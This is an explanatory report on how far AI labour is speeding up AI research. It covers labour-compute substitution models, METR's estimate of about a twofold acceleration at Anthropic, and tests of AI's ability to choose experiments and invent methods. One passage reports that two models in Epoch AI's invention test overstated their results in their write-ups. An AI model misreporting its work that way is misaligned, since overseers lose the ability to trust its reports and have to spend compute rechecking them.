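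The true figure is probably lower, since the employees' estimate is likely too high and staff time is only part of research effort. If labour has a weight of one-third and the elasticity is 1, a 9% gain for staff adds only about 3% to total effort. But the threshold is just as uncertain. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses once post-training is included, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the effect of each extra point to be growing. In a note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, they call the calibration "very loose" and say the evidence for any single bottleneck is not overwhelming.

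An appendix to the paper shows how scale-dependent ideas could stop the acceleration even if AI researchers were plentiful. In an extreme case, capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of methods and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 makes the model ten times as capable, but extra labour that raises A above 100 adds nothing until T grows.

Cunningham and colleagues add that laboratories may have found so many ideas of this kind because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute were fixed, they would have reason to look for methods that suit smaller runs. If such methods exist, labour might replace compute better over several years than past research suggests.

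In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) questions whether research labour can be treated as a single quantity. The standard formula implies that enough first-year students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks and assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between them, so the tasks AI cannot do limit total output. If AI could do half the tasks, unlimited AI labour would raise research output at most 6-fold. If it could do 90%, the maximum would be about 370-fold.

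An explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. But the model includes only the compute used to run AI researchers, not the compute needed for experiments and training. It therefore shows how far AI can replace human labour, and the 49% is estimated without considering a shortage of experiments.

### Data that would decide

Cunningham and colleagues make the simplest proposal, a cheap survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help to estimate the weights, but not so much the elasticity, because no manager could guess precisely enough to tell one elasticity from another. With equal weights, doubling labour speeds up progress by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5, 41% at 1 and 46% at 2.

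Larger changes in labour separate the possibilities much better. Ten times the labour gives 1.8, 3.2 or 4.3 times the pace. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams random amounts of labour and compute, using AI labour in place of people to reduce the cost. A laboratory could give some teams ten times the usual budget for AI agents and the usual number of chips, then compare their discoveries with those of other teams. It would have to test the discoveries in large models, since a team could otherwise succeed by finding ideas that work only in small ones.

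Such a trial would still measure the elasticity only for today's frontier. Researchers need to know whether useful tests have grown in size along with the largest training runs to choose between Whitfill and Wu's two versions. Ho and Whitfill recommend testing how well methods found in small training runs work in large ones, though only a few companies have enough compute to do this at frontier scale.

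Laboratories may already have much of the evidence in their records. For each method they adopted in the past five years, they could look up the smallest run that correctly showed it worked. If that size stayed near 10^20 FLOP while final runs grew 100-fold, raw compute would be the right input and extra labour could replace much of it. If it also grew 100-fold, a laboratory with many more researchers would still have to wait for larger tests. Laboratories would also need to retest some of the ideas they rejected, because records of adopted methods leave them out.

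## What has happened now that AI does much of the research work?

In 2026 AI made research labour far more plentiful at leading laboratories, which created a partial version of the trial that Cunningham and colleagues propose. The extra labour should have achieved almost nothing if chips were the only limit, but should have sped up progress nearly as much as the labour supply grew if labour was the main limit. The trial was partial because no laboratory held its chips constant, and nobody has a good measure of how much labour AI added.

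Infobae (2026), in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, reports from Anthropic's securities filing that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Such counts exaggerate the gain in productivity, as Anthropic warned when the increase was only eightfold. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

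### METR's measurement of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether AI labour sped up progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

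METR did not test unreleased models itself, but it saw their scores. It also learned when each model became available to most employees (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Those dates matter because a model can help with research inside the company long before it is released, or even if it never is.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

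| Basis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The main estimate is that Anthropic made almost two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. The confidence interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fit the data about equally well. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers'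 models.

An unusually slow period before October 2025 would also exaggerate the change. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview in an otherwise unchanged trend. Adding recent unreleased models makes that explanation hard to defend and a lasting change more plausible. It also raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

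METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors had a large influence in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which answers the objection that Anthropic's newest models may be better simply because they are much larger.

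Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes METR's estimates of progress in methods and the details of bottlenecks, which readers would need to tell a shortage of compute from a shortage of ideas. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion.

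Two other facts make the overall estimate of about 2 more believable. In August, Anthropic published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2, but Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. The result also surprised informed sceptics; according to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

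### What limits Anthropic's researchers now

A researcher whose account Brinsa reports said that coding an idea once took a day or two, so staff left some experiments undone. Now that AI writes the code, they try far more ideas. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written article, quotes two other remarks from METR's interviews. One researcher said people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. Another reported being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

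Forethought's interviewees predicted this in 2024, when they said that coding was the bottleneck for small experiments and running time was the bottleneck for large ones. Suppose a small experiment takes 12 hours to code and 4 hours to run. If AI cuts the coding to 1 hour, the researcher can finish 3.2 times as many experiments in the same time, and will need 3.2 times as many chips to run them. The same cut makes a large experiment that takes 12 hours to code and 300 hours to run only 4% faster.

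METR nevertheless saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next 12 months, according to Barlark. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) likewise reports that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration in that period. The researcher who felt short of compute could still be right, because more chips may speed up that person's work even though Anthropic can get enough of them to keep accelerating. Anthropic's willingness to pay extra for short-term chips in the third quarter suggests that it was trying to get enough. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so it is unclear whether METR assumed that the supply of chips would keep growing.

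Staff also voted by emoji in informal Slack polls. On average, they estimated that in October the best internal model sped up their own work about 12-fold, which METR treats as very loose evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows how strong such a claim is when taken literally. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy with no AI assistance if its technical employees instead did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Few staff are likely to have made that comparison when they voted.

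### How much extra labour would explain the speed-up?

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of overall progress takes much more than twice the labour. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Cotra first treats a model's effective compute as its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Suppose both normally triple each year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two years of progress in one year would mean 81-fold growth. If training compute still only triples, methods must improve 27-fold, which would normally take three years. Doubling the overall rate of progress therefore requires methods to improve three times as fast. Cotra estimates that they would need to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's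 share of it are uncertain.

Second, labour is only one input to finding better methods. If experiment compute matters equally and keeps growing as before, labour has to rise 4 to 9 times, the square of the required speed-up. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so Cotra thinks labour may now have to rise about 10 times. That is close to the figure of 12 in the staff poll, but both numbers are rough.

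Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that this kind of calculation gives AI too much credit because experiment compute did not stay on its old path. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here labour includes work by people and AI, compute means experiment compute, and progress is the rate at which methods improve. Each input equals 1 if it kept growing at its old rate. If methods improved 1.9 times as fast, several explanations fit the formula.

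| Explanation | Labour | Experiment compute | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour alone | 3.2 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Mostly labour | 2.3 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Both equally | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Experiment compute alone | 1 | 4.2 | 1.9 |

This leaves out Cotra's first step. If methods had to improve three times as fast, the formula would require either 7.4 times as much labour, with the other input unchanged, or three times as much of both inputs.

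Tadepalli expects labour and compute to grow equally, because more productive researchers make each chip more useful. In the formula, the progress gained from one more unit of compute is proportional to (labour/compute)^0.55, so doubling labour makes an extra chip 46% more valuable. If the price of chips hasn't changed, the company should add chips for experiments until the gain from another chip falls to its old level, which happens once experiment compute has also doubled.

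If AI multiplies labour by K and the company responds in this way, progress speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a log scale, labour contributes 55% of the effect and compute 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI, which gives 44% to AI's labour and 36% to experiment compute. The other 20% remains unexplained. For a speed-up of 1.9, AI's labour would account for a factor of 1.33, experiment compute for 1.26 and everything else for 1.14.

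METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, but compute used for experiments could still have contributed. A company can train its models on the expected amount of compute while using much more on the experiments that precede them.

### What Tadepalli concedes

Tadepalli assumes that each extra chip costs the same as the last, which he admits is probably false. To get more chips for experiments, Anthropic has to rent them in a tight market or divert them from training and serving customers. According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculates that AI would deserve credit for 80% of the joint effect of labour and compute only if the cost of an extra unit of compute rose about 2.5-fold each time experiment compute doubled. If labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other than the formula implies, AI's share stays below 75% even if that cost quadruples.

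Anthropic may also have been slow to move chips into research. For AI to account for 80% of the joint effect, the company would have had to make less than a third of the ideal shift after a full year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, because how to divide compute is one of the most important decisions a frontier laboratory makes.

The weights are uncertain too. A labour weight of about 90% would bring AI's share of the acceleration closer to METR's figure, but laboratories spend more on research compute than on staff, which suggests a weight below 55%. At a weight of one-third, which Ho and Whitfill's spending estimate implies, AI's share falls to 27%.

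He infers the growth in experiment compute from what a sensible company would do, which is the biggest gap in his case. Anthropic's total spending on compute rose 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. But OpenAI's computing capacity was already growing at least threefold a year up to the end of 2025, so most of Anthropic's rise may be normal for a fast-growing laboratory. Growth in experiment compute can explain an acceleration only if it was faster than before, and no published data show whether it was.

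Tadepalli also suggests that METR may have counted the effects of extra experiment compute as effects of AI, because Anthropic would have had little use for the extra chips without AI to write the experiments. Attributing these effects to either AI or compute is defensible, but someone deciding whether to restrict compute needs to know how fast progress would have been without the extra chips. Suppose that labour and experiment compute both rose 1.9-fold. Progress would not have accelerated without AI, but with AI and no extra chips it would have been 1.4 times as fast. Tadepalli thinks that his result strengthens the case for restricting compute.

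The speed-up is also compatible with very different limits on how much labour alone can accelerate progress. If labour and compute have equal weights, 12 times the labour would make progress 1.8 times as fast at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and 3.5 times as fast at an elasticity of 1. The staff poll therefore fits METR's estimate well if compute is a severe limit, but if labour increased only 3.6 times, the estimate would fit a much weaker limit. At an elasticity of 0.5, progress could never exceed twice its old pace without more experiment compute, so further acceleration in 2027 with an unchanged supply of chips would be strong evidence against that elasticity.

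### Can AI choose experiments well?

These calculations treat AI as a source of labour. A researcher who can test ten ideas in the time it used to take to test one also needs ten ideas worth testing, and has to decide which results justify a larger run.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* contains evidence on engineering and judgement. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. In another test, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The speedup rose from about 3x with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52x with Mythos Preview in April 2026.

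Anthropic tested Claude's judgement on real research sessions by comparing the next step it proposed with the one the human researcher chose. Claude Opus 4.7's proposal was better in 50% of cases and Mythos's in 60%, according to the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*. Always following Mythos would therefore lead to the better step more often than always following the researcher. But it would still lead to the worse step in 40% of cases, so a person who could recognise those cases would add a lot.

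Choosing the next step is also easier than choosing the project, because the researcher has already picked a question and set up the work. Anthropic had a commercial interest in these results. Tom's Hardware notes that the figures are unaudited and that the company published them days after filing to go public.

Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) measured how well models choose experiments, separately from how well they code. Each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions for eight open-ended AI research tasks, while the same coding agent always wrote and ran the code. The researchers compared each model's work on each task with the best attempt by any of 24 experts they had recruited.

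Claude Opus 5.5 used experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts' best attempts. Efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that the best models then were about a quarter as efficient as the experts.

This is the most direct evidence that better judgement can replace compute. If a laboratory got 2.3 times as much from every experiment, it would in effect have 2.3 times the experiment compute, and by Tadepalli's formula its progress would be about 45% faster. The real gain could be smaller, because researchers at a frontier company may choose experiments better than the recruits did, and they know a lot about what the company has already tried.

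### Can AI come up with new methods?

Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to find a training method as good as a recent one that people had invented and the models had not seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about AI's ability to invent.

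The first two models also overstated their results in their write-ups. This matters for the balance between labour and compute because if AI produces ten times as many proposals and exaggerates the results of the weak ones, somebody has to rerun the experiments to find out which proposals work. Checking then uses up some of the compute saved by better choices.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested AI agents on whole research projects, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute for each question. They did all the engineering without human help, but the papers' original authors, who graded the work, rejected both results.

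A post about these case studies, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, explains why the researchers designed the test this way. Most benchmarks for AI research use narrow tasks that a program can grade. Open-ended questions can't be graded this way, and a researcher may have to change the question after seeing the first results. Only the papers' authors knew enough to judge whether an answer was good, though they might have preferred answers that resembled their own.

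METR's latest tests of public models show a similar weakness. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added more open-ended tasks to METR's usual ones in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's employees considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models continued to improve exponentially on tasks with clear answers.

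These tests can be compared with real inventions from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model of 124 million parameters to a fixed loss in the shortest time on eight chips. One of those inventions, Muon, cut the training time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. It changed how the optimiser works, which is a deeper change than making existing code run faster.

AI has produced some impressive gains of the shallower kind. In January 2026, Yuksekgonul and colleagues' method, TTT-Discover, improved a piece of chip code used in AlphaFold by more than 15% over the best human version. The engineers who set the task thought TTT-Discover used much the same strategy as the best human solutions but carried it out better. Faster code lets a laboratory run more experiments, but this result does not show that AI could have invented Muon.

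### Why the results differ

The tests cover different parts of research. *TasteVal* supplies the question and measures how well models choose experiments. In Epoch AI's test, the model is given a goal and must come up with a new method, while Kirgis and colleagues required the agents to produce an answer that would satisfy experts. A model could choose informative experiments and still lack the idea that makes a method work. Each test covers only a few of the more than 60 tasks that Epoch AI has listed as making up research at a frontier company.

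The two studies also used different human standards. Epoch AI compared its models with a method that had already succeeded. Many researchers may have looked for improvements to training at about the same time and found nothing as good, so most people would probably do badly on this test too. Jaffe and Sherburn compared models with experts who had attempted the same tasks. A model could therefore beat every expert in their study and still not match the best idea from the whole field.

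Some of the disagreement comes from timing. Kirgis and colleagues published in July, before Opus 5.5 existed, and Epoch AI's main results also come from older models. If efficiency doubles every three months, results from the summer soon go out of date. But Jaffe and Sherburn measured that rate only for choosing experiments, and invention may improve more slowly.

All the samples are small. Two papers are too few to give a reliable success rate, and one training method may be unusually easy or hard to find. Judgement is also hard to score because experts often disagree. TASTE is a separate test of choosing the better of two safety research proposals. Anthropic researchers kept 92 comparisons on which people tended to agree, but they still estimate that another researcher would agree with the chosen answers only 77% of the time.

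Results on well-defined tasks may also exaggerate how far AI can work alone. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task length that benchmark trends suggest models should manage 80% of the time with OpenAI's and Google's own data on real work. The benchmark estimate is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Real projects are messier, and a model may misunderstand what the researcher wants or lack information that colleagues take for granted.

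These differences help explain how Anthropic could speed up so much while models failed at complete research projects. Its researchers can choose the questions, reject weak proposals and give AI the parts it does well. METR reports that AI cannot yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although staff described "signs of life". Most of the benefit so far therefore seems to come from AI working with people who still make the main decisions.

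### Judging ideas that need scale

None of these tests shows whether AI can recognise an idea that fails in small models but would help a frontier model. The speedrun uses a model of 124 million parameters, and Anthropic's code-speed test also uses a small model. An improvement can succeed on either test without working at larger scale.

The budgets in the tests of invention and open-ended research were also far too small for a frontier training run. At $2 an hour, $5,000 buys 2,500 chip-hours. At 25% utilisation, that is about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or a ten-thousandth of a frontier run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the agents had to divide their budget among many experiments. They could have studied an existing large model, but they could not have tested a new way of training one. *TasteVal* almost certainly has the same limit, since its organisers could not pay for frontier training runs for eight tasks,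 24 experts and a series of models.

Skill at choosing small experiments might even mislead a laboratory. An AI system that learns which changes quickly lower the loss in small models will favour ideas that help at that scale, and it could become extremely efficient at finding them while still rejecting ideas whose multipliers rise with scale. Training it on the results of large runs would help, but such runs are few and laboratories keep most of the results private.

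METR's study of Anthropic provides some evidence at full scale, because its benchmark scores are from frontier models. The changes that people and AI chose together improved those models faster than before. But we can't tell from the scores who recognised the valuable ideas, or how many good ideas the company rejected after a small test.

A laboratory could find out by giving the blind test suggested earlier to an AI system and to experienced researchers, then comparing how well each predicts from small-scale results which ideas succeeded in large models. The ideas would have to be unpublished, because the newer models in Epoch AI's test had already been trained on the answer, and they would have to include several that looked bad at first but later proved useful.
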